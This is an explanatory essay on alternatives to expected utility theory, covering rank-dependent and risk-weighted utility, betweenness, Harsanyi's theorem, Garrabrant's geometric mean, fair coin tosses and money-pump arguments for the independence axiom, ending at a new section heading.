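Rank-dependent agents satisfy a restricted form of Savage's principle, which economists call comonotonic independence. "Comonotonic" means ordered in the same way. As Starmer states the axiom, if two prospects share an outcome, replacing it in both with the same new outcome must not change the preference between them, provided the ranking of outcomes within each prospect stays the same.

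The Allais lotteries fall outside this proviso. Tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 in L2 but less in L3, so replacing the shared million with $0 changes which tickets are the worst. But if we start from L3 and L4 and make tickets 12 to 100 cost the agent money instead of paying nothing, those tickets remain the worst, as they already were, alone or tied. The agent scores both lotteries lower, but L4 still scores 0.0079 higher than L3 however large the loss, so the agent still prefers it.

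Buchak states her axioms in terms of trade-offs. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓, so the worse result of a bet on a fair coin gets two-thirds of the weight. The agent is indifferent between the two bets in each of the first three rows below, but not in the last.

| Bet on a fair coin | Score | Alternative bet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | 56.7 | Heads $0, tails $170 | 56.7 |
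| Heads $110, tails $150 | 123.3 | Heads $100, tails $170 | 123.3 |
| Heads $10, tails $50 | 23.3 | Heads $0, tails $70 | 23.3 |
| Heads $110, tails $50 | 70 | Heads $100, tails $70 | 80 |

An extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails as long as heads is the worse result. In the last row tails is worse, and the extra $10 is no longer enough. Expected utility theory forbids this pattern. Its axiom of unrestricted trade-off consistency requires, roughly, that if two improvements make up for the same loss in one case, they are interchangeable in every case. Defenders of the axiom object that an agent who violates it does not evaluate outcomes consistently. Buchak replies that the agent can value the outcomes the same way throughout and still give an outcome more weight when it is the worst one in a gamble. She compares this to thinking it acceptable to take $20 from the best-off person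 to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the other way round. Her axiom requires consistent trade-offs only among gambles in which the events rank in the same order.

Another of Buchak's axioms rules out the possibility that the agent is simply a pessimist, who thinks heads more likely whenever heads would be bad. In effect, an agent must always prefer to attach the better of two prizes to the event it considers more likely, whatever the prizes are, and this gives it stable beliefs. Together with the remaining axioms, this determines a single probability function, a single r, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* under the same title, objects that the theorem needs an implausibly rich stock of possible acts, but adds that expected utility theory has the same problem when it follows Savage's method.

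### Betweenness

In the 1980s Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel weakened independence in a different way, to an axiom called betweenness. If an agent prefers A to B, betweenness requires it to rank any mixture of the two below A and above B. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it must also be indifferent between them and any mixture of them. Independence implies betweenness, but betweenness doesn't directly restrict how the agent ranks A and B when each is mixed with a third prospect, so it allows the Allais choices.

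In Marschak's triangle, betweenness keeps the lines that join equally good prospects straight but allows them to have different slopes. Payró, in *Mixture-betweenness* (2025), describes how to value prospects in a way that produces such lines. The value γ of a prospect p solves γ = u(p, γ), where u(p, γ) is an ordinary expected utility for each fixed γ. Prospects of equal value therefore share a utility function, which makes their line straight. This function can vary with γ, so the lines need not be parallel.

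The weighted utility theory of Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon is a simple member of this family. It assigns each outcome a weight g as well as a utility u, and divides the sum of p × g × u over all outcomes by the sum of p × g. If the utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2, and g is 11 for $0 and 1 for both prizes, L1 scores 1, L2 scores 1.09/1.10 ≈ 0.991, L3 scores 0.11/9.90 ≈ 0.011, and L4 scores 0.20/10 = 0.02. These scores are almost the same as the example agent's, although the rule is different, so we can't tell from the Allais choices alone which rule a person follows.

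The two rules treat mixtures differently. The example agent is indifferent between $1M for certain and a 70.7% chance of $5M, scoring both at 1, since 2 × 0.707² is 1. But it scores a coin toss between them at only about 0.85, which violates betweenness. The weighted-utility agent is indifferent between $1M for certain and an 11/12 chance of $5M, and it scores both prospects and a coin toss between them at 1.

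Payró extends the Chew-Dekel result from lotteries to abstract objects that can be mixed, and applies it to choices where the agent has to form its own beliefs. In one example, an investor chooses between a safe asset and a firm that pays back three times the stake if its technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor prefers the safe asset for small sums but switches to the firm for large ones, out of fear of missing out. Under the usual assumptions about the utility of money, this switch violates independence. In Payró's model, the investor's belief that the technology will succeed can vary with how good the whole option is. Because he motivates the model with fear of missing out and the illusion of control, it widens the range of behaviour that betweenness can describe but adds little to the case that such agents are rational. Starmer sees little intuitive appeal even in the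 axiom behind weighted utility, and presumes that theorists adopted it because it yields a simple formula.

### Expected utility in the neighbourhood

Mark Machina showed in 1982 that many non-linear rules still behave like expected utility for small changes. A score V that varies smoothly with the probabilities is almost linear in them near any given prospect, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. The rate at which V changes as an outcome's probability rises acts as a utility for that outcome, and Machina called the function that gives these utilities a local utility function. An agent comparing slight variations on a prospect ranks them as an expected utility maximiser with that function would.

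The example agent scores any prospect over the three Allais prizes as (1 − q)² + s², where q is the chance of $0 and s is the chance of $5M. If one percentage point of probability moves from $1M to $0, about (1 − q)/s points must move from $1M to $5M to compensate the agent. At L4, where q is 0.9 and s is 0.1, that is one point, the same as for an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. At L2, where q is 0.01 and s is still 0.1, it is 9.9 points. The agent therefore acts near L4 as if $5M were twice as good as $1M, but near L2 as if it were only about 1.1 times as good.

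Machina used this method to recover standard results without independence. For example, an agent whose local utility function for money is concave at every prospect is averse to risk everywhere. He also conjectured that people become more risk-averse as their prospects improve, which would explain both of Allais's effects. The example agent only partly fits this conjecture. If its chance of $5M rises from 10% to 50% while its chance of $0 stays at 1%, its prospects improve, but the extra chance of $5M it requires to accept one more percentage point of $0 falls from 9.9 points to about 2.

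This is reassuring for economists because much of the familiar mathematics still applies. It does less to defend agents who violate independence, because no single utility function covers both L2 and L4, and a critic wants to know why the agent's terms of exchange should differ so much between them.

### Descriptions and norms

Most of these theorists were trying to predict behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 is explicitly psychological. In it, people first simplify the options with rules of thumb, then evaluate them as gains and losses from a reference point, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size. The original theory weighted single probabilities, as in the rule that violates dominance, but the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities, as Quiggin did. Quiggin also meant his theory to describe behaviour. He proposed an r that overweights small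 probabilities and underweights large ones, but leaves even chances unchanged. According to Starmer, fifty years of experiments support this general shape, though not the crossing point at 50%.

Such a description may even suggest that people who violate independence are mistaken. If r measures how people distort probabilities, as some psychologists suppose, then someone who follows it has misjudged the odds and should correct the error. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) points out that Buchak's formula is mathematically the same as Quiggin's. But Buchak intends hers as a norm, so she needs an interpretation of r on which following it is not an error.

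Her interpretation begins with the idea that decision theory is about taking the means to one's ends. An agent must judge how much it wants each possible result (its utilities) and how likely each action is to bring that result about (its probabilities). But sometimes one action guarantees something the agent wants moderately, while another offers a chance of something it wants far more. Two agents could agree about the value of every sum of money and about every probability, and still disagree about this choice. One may think the best way to pursue money is to make sure of a decent amount, while the other may think it is to try for a fortune. An agent must therefore also decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better.

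On Buchak's account, r represents this decision, which concerns how the agent structures the pursuit of its aims. It is neither a belief about how the world is nor a desire for more or less risk. Expected utility theory settles the decision the same way for every agent, with r(p) = p. Buchak argues that rationality does not require all agents to share one r, just as it does not require them to share one utility function.

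Her argument still rules out some weightings. In Easwaran's summary, means-end reasoning requires any possible improvement to count in a gamble's favour, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability. This is why r has to increase. A rule based only on the worst case violates the requirement, because improving any other outcome adds nothing to the gamble's value.

To show that r is distinct from the curvature of utility, Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse a toss to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Few people would refuse every such bet. An agent who values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p² scores the small bet at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5 and refuses it, but will risk losing $1,000 for a chance to win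 more than $3,000.

Some decision theorists will object to the example of two agents with the same utilities. They define utility only as the quantity whose expectation an agent maximises, so two agents who rank gambles differently cannot have the same utilities. The representation theorem helps answer this objection because it derives both utilities and r from preferences, without appeal to how strongly the agent feels. Pettigrew (2020) raises a different challenge in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, arguing that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.

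A defender of expected utility can also accept that there is a third decision to make and hold that it has only one right answer. Similarly, most decision theorists think that beliefs must obey the laws of probability, even though beliefs vary between agents. Buchak grants that there may be good arguments for averaging, but thinks her account of what violators are doing puts the burden of proof on those who say averaging is required. The means-end argument does shift the burden, but it cannot rule out that someone will meet it.

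### The charge of preferring what is worse

One objection to departing from expected utility theory treats an expectation as an estimate. The example agent has an expected utility of 1.09 for L2 and 1 for L1, but still chooses L1. According to *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (a 2014 blog post), anyone who departs from the theory has preferences that don't match their own estimates of what the acts are worth. The obvious reply is that a gamble's value as a means need not be an estimate of its result. Easwaran regards treating expected utility as an estimate as a formal convenience that isn't needed to compare gambles.

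A dominance argument is harder to answer. In *Risk and Rationality*, another review of Buchak's book, Ahmed states a principle he calls event-wise dominance. If we divide the possible states into events, and an act is at least as good as its rival given each event and better given some event, then it is better overall. Given that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, L1 pays $1M and L2 becomes G, so the example agent prefers L2. Given any other ticket, both pay $1M and the agent is indifferent. By the principle it should prefer L2 overall, yet it prefers L1. If we add a dollar to what L2 pays on tickets 12 to 100, the agent strictly prefers L2 given either event but still prefers L1 overall.

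Buchak replies that dominance constrains preference only when it holds in every state. She accepts this weaker principle, state-wise dominance, but it does not apply here. Splitting the event "tickets 1 to 11" into individual tickets shows that L1 is better on ticket 1, where L2 pays nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer L1 as well as a reason to prefer L2, and the role of r is to balance such reasons.

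Ahmed thinks that whatever makes dominance attractive supports the stronger principle. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. One gives you X on heads, the other gives you Y on heads, and both give you some prize Z on tails. It seems obvious that you should take the bet with X, but Buchak's theory allows you to prefer the bet with Y. The example agent does so if X is a 75% chance of $5M and both Y and Z are $1M. It scores X at 1.125 and Y at 1, but it scores the bet with X at 0.906 and the bet with Y, which is a certain $1M, at 1.

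Ahmed's coin bet is an instance of the independence axiom with p set at one half. Someone who already doubts the axiom can say that the bet with X looks obviously better only while we treat X as a prize and forget that it may pay nothing. When Y and Z are both $1M, choosing the bet with X gives up a guaranteed $1M. This makes the agent's preference intelligible, but, as Briggs points out, the agent can no longer work out the value of a complicated gamble from the separate values of its parts. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, but do not think her theory handles risk adequately either.

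Ahmed also makes the argument about L1 and L2 in terms of information. With the extra dollar on tickets 12 to 100, the agent knows that it would choose L2 if it learned that the winning ticket was among the first eleven, and also if it learned that it was not. Yet it chooses L1 as long as it has learned neither, and it may even pay not to find out.

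## Can it be rational to prefer a coin toss to either of its results?

Buchak rejects Ahmed's dominance principle but accepts the weaker state-wise version, on which an act that turns out at least as well as its rival in every state is at least as good overall. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond described a choice that seems to violate even this principle, and for a good reason. Someone must give an indivisible good to one of two people who want and deserve it equally. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than pick one, because the toss gives both a chance.

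*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) describes a mother with the same preference. She has one treat and two children, here called Rosa and Tom. The table shows who gets the treat.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Rosa | Rosa | Rosa |
| Give it to Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Toss the coin | Rosa | Tom |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the mother considers the results of all three acts equally good. By the weaker principle she should be indifferent between the acts, yet she strictly prefers the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call this principle State Dominance and regard the example as a challenge to every theory that includes the principle. People who make the Allais choices do not violate State Dominance by preferring L1 to L2, because L1 pays more if ticket 1 wins.

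### Harsanyi's theorem

Diamond was attacking a theorem that John Harsanyi had published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a society ranks prospects by expected utility, that the social ranking also satisfies the expected utility axioms, and that it treats two prospects as equally good whenever all the members are indifferent between them. He proved that the social ranking must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

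In outline, the proof represents each prospect by a list of the members' expected utilities. The assumption about indifference means that the social expected utility depends only on this list. When two prospects are mixed half and half, each member's expected utility for the mixture is the average of their expected utilities for the two prospects, and the social expected utility is likewise the average of the two social expected utilities. A function that always turns averages into averages is a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

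Let a child's utility be 1 with the treat and 0 without it, and let p be Rosa's chance of getting it. The weighted sum is wp + v(1 − p), where w and v are the weights for Rosa and Tom. If w is larger, it is best to give Rosa the treat, and if v is larger, it is best to give Tom the treat. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same for every p, so a mother who follows Harsanyi may toss a coin but has no reason to.

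Whatever the choice of utilities or weights, an expected utility maximiser cannot rank a mixture above both of its components. The expected utility of pA + (1 − p)B is the average of the expected utilities of A and B, weighted by p and 1 − p, so it cannot be higher than both. The independence axiom gives the same result. If the agent prefers A to B, replacing B with A in the mixture must improve it. The result is A, so the mixture is worse than A. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, the replacement changes nothing, and the mixture is exactly as good as A. The mother's preference also violates betweenness, so the theories of Chew and Dekel cannot accommodate it either.

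The example agent, with r(p) = p², never prefers a coin toss to both of its results either. Since p² curves upwards, the weight of any gain in an even mixture of two prospects is at most the average of its weights in the two, so the mixture scores at most the average of their scores. This is why the agent violated betweenness by scoring a coin toss between two equally good prospects below both of them. Dislike of risk and love of fair tosses both violate independence, but the first can make an agent rank such a toss below its results, while the second can make it rank the toss above them.

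According to Mongin's *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), Amartya Sen took up Diamond's criticism in 1970 and Harsanyi responded in 1975. Diamond and Sen were willing to accept the sure-thing principle for individual choices and denied only that it governs social choices. Harsanyi rejected this exemption. His theorem does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that the social ranking satisfies independence, which Diamond denies. But it implies that if Diamond's supporters keep expected utility for individuals and respect unanimous indifference, their social ranking cannot both satisfy the expected utility axioms and prefer the toss.

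Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference by how the mother values chances. If a 50% chance of the treat were worth half as much as the treat, giving each child that chance would be worth no more than giving one child the treat for certain. They suggest that chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, as money does on the usual view, so a 50% chance is worth more than half as much as the treat. For example, if a chance p is worth √p, the toss gives each child something worth 0.71, or 1.41 in total, while giving the treat to Rosa produces a total of 1. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that a rational person may value chances this way.

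A concern for equality does not always favour the toss. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes wanting people's expected utilities to be close together from wanting their final utilities to be close together. Someone who cares about final utilities can judge how fair each outcome is and then take the expectation of those judgements, which satisfies independence. A mother who does this will find the toss no fairer than an outright gift, because one child goes without either way. She has a reason to use the coin only if she wants the children's expected utilities to be close together.

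### Garrabrant's geometric mean

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays, defends a general theory of choice that prefers such tosses. His agent serves several parties, each with a utility function whose values are never negative. It works out each party's expected utility for a prospect and then takes the weighted geometric mean across the parties:

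E(u₁)^w₁ × E(u₂)^w₂ × … × E(uₙ)^wₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1.

With one treat, two children and equal weights, the score is the square root of p(1 − p), which ranks tosses in the same order as p(1 − p) itself. Since p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², it peaks at 0.25 when the toss is even. It falls to 0.1875 if one child has three times the chance of the other, and to 0 if either child is certain to get the treat. If Rosa's weight is w and Tom's is 1 − w, the best toss gives each child a chance equal to their weight.

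Garrabrant multiplies people's utilities because we have no good way to compare them between people. Expected utility theory leaves the unit of each person's utility function arbitrary. If we multiply all of Rosa's utilities by ten, a weighted sum may switch from favouring Tom to favouring Rosa, but the geometric score of every prospect rises by the same factor, so the geometric ranking stays the same. If the weights are equal and each party's zero is what it would get without an agreement, the geometric rule is the one John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950.

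Garrabrant also shows that the rule has something in common with both utilitarianism and egalitarianism. If we rescale utilities so that everyone's expected utility is 1 for the prospect that maximises the geometric mean, that prospect also maximises both the sum of expected utilities and the expected utility of whoever is worst off. For the treat, this means doubling both children's utilities. The sum is then 2 whatever the mother does, but the lower expected utility is highest with an even toss, so the preference for tossing comes entirely from the egalitarian side.

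The ranking depends on where we set zero. If going without the treat has a utility of 0, then giving the treat to Rosa scores 0, and so does throwing it away, though any sensible mother would think that worse. We can avoid this by setting the utilities at 1 without the treat and 2 with it. The even toss then scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, giving the treat to either child scores 2, and throwing it away scores 1. Unlike a sum of utilities, the geometric mean needs a zero for each person but doesn't need a common unit for everyone's utilities.

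Another use of the geometric mean obeys the independence axiom. An agent that maximises the geometric mean of its wealth across states, weighted by their probabilities, is maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, which is an expected utility. This agent takes the logarithm in each state and then averages by probability, whereas Garrabrant's agent averages each party's results by probability first and then takes the logarithm, which makes its score non-linear in the probabilities. Garrabrant's list of geometric techniques includes Kelly betting, which obeys independence because it sizes each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

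### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Garrabrant's main case against the axiom concerns a married couple who must choose where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered an exceptional job in California. He would like moving there far better than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they think they should go to Atlanta, because Bob already benefits more than Alice in the worlds where he gets the job.

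The couple therefore prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston. This violates independence. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but his story works if Alice values Atlanta at 3 and the other two places at 2, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 3 and California at 10.

| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
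|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 | 10.4 |

The product responds to proportional changes. If California is not an option, moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by half but cuts Bob's by two-thirds. If California is an option, the same change raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. The sum is higher for Boston in both cases, and no other weights would make the ranking switch between them.

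If the offer falls through and Garrabrant's couple can then pay a penny to move to Boston instead of Atlanta, they refuse. They would have paid if California had never been a possibility, but they still take into account the worlds in which Bob got his job, so they are content with Atlanta.

Some critics reply that an ordinary utility function can represent the couple if it takes account of whether the offer came. Atlanta after a failed application and Atlanta when nobody ever mentioned California are then different outcomes, and the couple may value the first more than Boston and the second less. This fits the story as told, but with the utilities above, the product favours Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of an offer was greater than one third. If it was 20%, the couple should go to Boston when no offer comes. The utility function would therefore also have to depend on how likely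 the offer once was. Outcomes would then include past probabilities, and whether this preserves the axiom or deprives it of content depends on how finely an agent may describe outcomes.

Others argue from Harsanyi's theorem that the only rational way to merge two people's preferences is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. This is circular as an argument for independence, because the theorem assumes that the merged agent satisfies the axiom. Garrabrant can add that the parties may not agree to such a merger. When their goals are opposed, maximising a weighted sum often means pursuing the more promising goal and giving the other party nothing, and a party that foresees this will refuse to join. He concedes that if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate, the couple should maximise a sum and settle the rest by payment, but in his example the decision is too big for that.

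The appeal to Harsanyi becomes much stronger if the couple chooses the weights by bargaining. Suppose they consider the whole situation, including the 80% chance of California, and agree to give Alice's utility three times the weight of Bob's. Atlanta then scores 10, Boston 9 and California 16. An expected utility maximiser with these scores goes to California if it can and to Atlanta if it can't, and it doesn't want to change this plan when the offer fails. In general, if the parties can randomise, every plan that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Garrabrant's rule can therefore set the weights, and an agent that satisfies independence can carry out the plan. Independence is still violated, but only in how the couple would have bargained over different prospects, so the merged agent looks more like an ordinary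 rational agent with negotiated goals than a new kind of rational agent.

Another objection is that a couple's bargaining rule is a procedure, not a preference. Committees and markets often have good practical reasons to follow procedures that would be odd in a person, and this tells us little about how a person should choose. Garrabrant replies by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot, and he thinks a person can reasonably treat their own different kinds of preference as Alice and Bob treat each other. The comparison is doubtful, because Alice has a complaint if Bob always gets his way, but it is not clear that I am unfair to my wish for a quiet life if I always follow my ambition. The case for fairness within a single agent needs some reason to think that the agent's parts have claims on one another.

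Machina's example of the mother does not depend on this comparison, because she is one person with one set of preferences who wants to be fair to her children. If her preference is reasonable, then at least one agent can reasonably rank a mixture above both of its components, whatever we conclude about couples.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the coin lands heads, so Rosa should get the treat. If the mother now considers only what can still happen, giving Rosa the treat scores 0 and a new toss scores 0.25. Her scoring rule hasn't changed, so she still prefers a toss and tosses again, after which she faces the same problem.

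She would even give up some of the treat to toss again. Suppose a neighbour lends her the coin for each new toss in return for a tenth of whatever is left of the treat. After the first toss she can give Rosa the whole treat, for a score of 0, or toss for the remaining nine-tenths, for a score of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. She gives up the tenth and tosses, then does the same after the next toss. After ten such exchanges about 35% of the treat is left, and neither child has had any of it. Both children could have expected more if she had kept to the first result.

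The problem remains even if an outright gift scores more than 0. If the mother values each child's chance p at √p times the size of the treat, a gift to Rosa scores 1 and a new toss with the whole treat scores 1.41. She will still toss again whenever doing so uses up less than 29% of the remaining treat. A deadline would end the tossing, because she would have no time to repeat the last toss. A purely forward-looking mother who could predict her own choices would skip the earlier tosses and wait for the last one.

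An agent who plans ahead may reject a coin toss that she prefers. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a decision maker who can give a good to one person or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets a slightly smaller one. She prefers the toss because she cares about spreading chances. Once the coin has landed, however, nobody still has an open chance, and she would rather give the full good to the first person than the smaller one to the winner. If she foresees this, she gives the good to the first person without tossing the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conclusion is too pessimistic, since people often use coins to treat one another fairly.

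Their solution is to count the chances the children had in the first toss. If the mother would toss again after a win for Rosa but not after a win for Tom, Rosa's overall chance is one quarter and Tom's is three quarters. This plan scores 0.1875, while keeping to the first result whoever wins scores 0.25. The mother can therefore use the same rule before and after the toss, provided that she applies it to the chances each child had from the beginning. If chances are valuable in themselves, Tom has already received something even though he lost, and a second toss would take away part of what Rosa received.

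This answer works only against a mother who would toss again after only one of the two results. If she would toss again after either, both children still have an even chance overall, and the plan scores 0.25 as long as tossing carries no penalty. Such a penalty would then be her only reason to stop. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, which they think is compatible with their own, that the treat belongs to Rosa once she has won. Such a right rules out a second toss whichever child won the first, but it rests on a moral rule about lotteries, not on a way of scoring chances.

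A mother who keeps to the result because of past chances violates separability, the principle that only what can still happen should affect her choice. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, conclude that anyone who cares about fair procedures, and not only about fair results, must give up either separability or dynamic consistency. They extend the point to the person who loses. Suppose a random device offers someone either a whole pie or none of it, with equal probability. If they accept, a bystander gets the rest, and if they refuse, nobody gets anything. Someone offered none may still accept because they had a fair chance of getting it all. Machina defends counting past risks in this way as part of a general reply to the charge that people who violate independence cannot keep to their plans.

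Trautmann and Wakker expected many people to favour fair chances before an uncertain event and fair results after it. Andreoni and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with lottery tickets. One of twenty tickets will win a prize, and household A already holds the ten red ones by luck. Most people give all ten blue tickets to household B, so that each household has an even chance. But if they can divide the blue tickets again after learning that the winning ticket is blue, most split them equally between A and B. This is the mother's second toss in another form. With this second division, A wins for certain if the winning ticket is red and half the time if it is blue, so its overall chance is 75%. This pattern was the most common one in the experiment, and it did not fade with experience.

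If these people wanted equal overall chances and merely failed to keep to their plan, they should have been eager to commit to it in advance. About 40% of participants did prefer commitment, while about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But those most likely to switch disproportionately preferred flexibility, and Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of the others chose commitment to avoid answering twice. Many participants who had to give complete instructions in advance also assigned all the blue tickets to B and asked for an equal division if a blue ticket won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for the simple rule of treating people equally whenever one has to make an allocation. Such people are not changing their minds, but the mother cannot use their rule to defend her toss as a way of giving both sides the same chance, because the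 rule makes A three times as likely to win as B.

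## Can an agent that violates independence be made to pay for what it already has?

The mother who borrowed a coin for every new toss lost most of the treat because she never looked ahead. An agent that predicts its own later choices avoids this kind of loss. But looking ahead can also cause the example agent, which has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M, to lose money.

### A fee for keeping a million

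Decision theorists draw problems with several steps as decision trees. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, while the branch taken at a chance node depends on an event outside the agent's control, with known probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. A plan specifies what to do at each choice node the agent might reach. Because the probabilities are known, each plan gives a lottery over final outcomes, which the agent can score like any other lottery.

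Von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended reducing the whole decision tree to a single choice between plans. The economist Hammond (1991) objects in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* that real decisions are rarely irrevocable, so people can change their minds partway through.

Suppose the example agent owns $1M, and someone is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The agent knows the following rules.

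- Before the draw, it can pay a small fee. If it pays, it keeps the rest of its $1M and hears no more of the matter.
- If it refuses and the draw produces one of tickets 12 to 100, it keeps its $1M.
- If it refuses and the draw produces one of tickets 1 to 11, it can either keep its $1M or swap it for G, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of $0.

The agent decides whether to pay the fee by backward induction, working from the end of the tree to the start. If it gets the chance to swap, it will, because it scores G at 1.653 and $1M at 1. Refusing the fee therefore gives it a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing, which is L2 from Allais's example and scores 0.9901. Paying a fee that lowers its utility by c gives it 1 − c for certain, so it will pay if c is less than 0.0099. That limit is equivalent to $9,900 if utility rises evenly from $0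 to $1M, and to more if utility is concave.

Whichever ticket wins, the agent ends up with $1M minus the fee, when it could have had the whole $1M by refusing both the fee and the swap. It has paid for what it already had, although it knew all the rules in advance.

The fee is larger if a fair coin replaces the eleven tickets and G is a 71% chance of $5M. The agent will still swap if it gets the chance (1.008 against 1), but before the toss it scores the whole gamble at only 0.857. It will therefore pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than 0.143, about a seventh of the utility of $1M.

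The loss depends on how the agent deals with its own future choices. The table compares naive, sophisticated and resolute agents that use the same scoring rule, when the fee is 0.005.

| Agent | Before the draw | On tickets 1 to 11 | Resulting prospect | Score before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the fee and plans to keep the $1M | Swaps | L2 | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee | Gets no offer | $1M minus the fee | 0.995 |
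| Resolute | Refuses the fee and plans to keep the $1M | Keeps the $1M | $1M | 1 |

The naive agent pays nothing but ends up with the prospect it scored lowest at the start. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also end up with L2, but on purpose. The resolute agent gets the prospect it scored highest, but on tickets 1 to 11 it has to turn down a gamble it prefers to its $1M, and defenders of resolute choice have to explain why it would. Only the sophisticated agent loses money for certain, and some of its defenders consider the fee a reasonable price for avoiding a choice it can foresee.

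### The assumptions behind the pump

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) sketches a general version of this pump in a note, and *Money-Pump Arguments* develops it as the Independence Money Pump. It works against any agent that prefers A to B but prefers the mixture pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. The agent starts with the mixture containing B. It can pay a small sum to keep this mixture with no later chance to swap. If it doesn't pay, it can swap B for A if the event with probability p occurs. It foresees that it would swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the mixture containing A, and it pays to avoid that. In the case above, A is G, while B and C are both $1M.

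To conclude that such preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on six assumptions.

- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- A margin of preference: an agent that prefers one prospect to another would still prefer it at some small cost. Otherwise it could escape every pump by never being willing to pay.
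- Separability: only what the agent can still reach matters.
- Possibility: an agent could face this tree.
- Invulnerability: if certain preferences would force an agent to do something irrational in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

Backward induction is controversial because it often relies on predicting what an agent would do after choosing irrationally, and such an agent has little reason to trust its own later choices. This pump needs no such prediction, because paying the fee ends the tree. Suppose that refusing the fee were rational. The agent would then reach the swap without having chosen irrationally and would accept it, so refusing would amount to choosing L2. But the agent prefers paying the fee to L2, so refusing isn't rational.

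### From the weakest form of the axiom to the full one

So far the argument establishes only a weaker version of independence, which says that mixing must not reverse a preference. Expected utility theory needs the full axiom, and an agent can violate it merely by being indifferent between the two mixtures.

The example agent does this too. It prefers an 82.3% chance of $5M to a certain $1M (1.354 against 1), but it scores an even chance of that gamble or $1M at 1, the same as a certain $1M. Suppose it has $1M, and someone threatens to offer to swap this for the gamble if a coin lands heads. The agent won't pay to prevent the offer, because it expects to accept, and it values an even chance of the gamble or $1M the same as the $1M it already has.

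The solution is to make the better prospect slightly worse. Gustafsson does this by slightly reducing each outcome, but for the example agent it is simpler to lower the chance of $5M to 80%. The agent still prefers the gamble to $1M (1.28 against 1), but now scores the coin toss at 0.97, below 1. Its preference therefore reverses, and it will pay any fee that lowers its score by less than 0.03.

In general, this step requires three more assumptions. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare the mixtures. A dominance principle ensures that worsening A also worsens its mixture, and transitivity ensures that the worsened mixture then ranks below the mixture with B. Gustafsson suspected that arguments of this kind could not establish completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers a pump that is meant to do so, but it needs further principles about how cautious an agent should be when it may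 later face two options it can't compare. The example agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and dominance, so a defender of that agent cannot object to them.

Gustafsson invents a rule called Cancelling Utility Theory that satisfies the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and continuity) and never reverses a preference, but doesn't maximise expected utility. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a prospect's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if that would be negative. A certain good outcome scores 1 and a certain neutral one scores 0, but if we mix each evenly with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score 0. Nobody would want to follow this rule, and the dominance principle rules it out, because replacing the neutral outcome in the mixture with a good one doesn't raise the score.

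### A pump for everyone who makes the Allais choices

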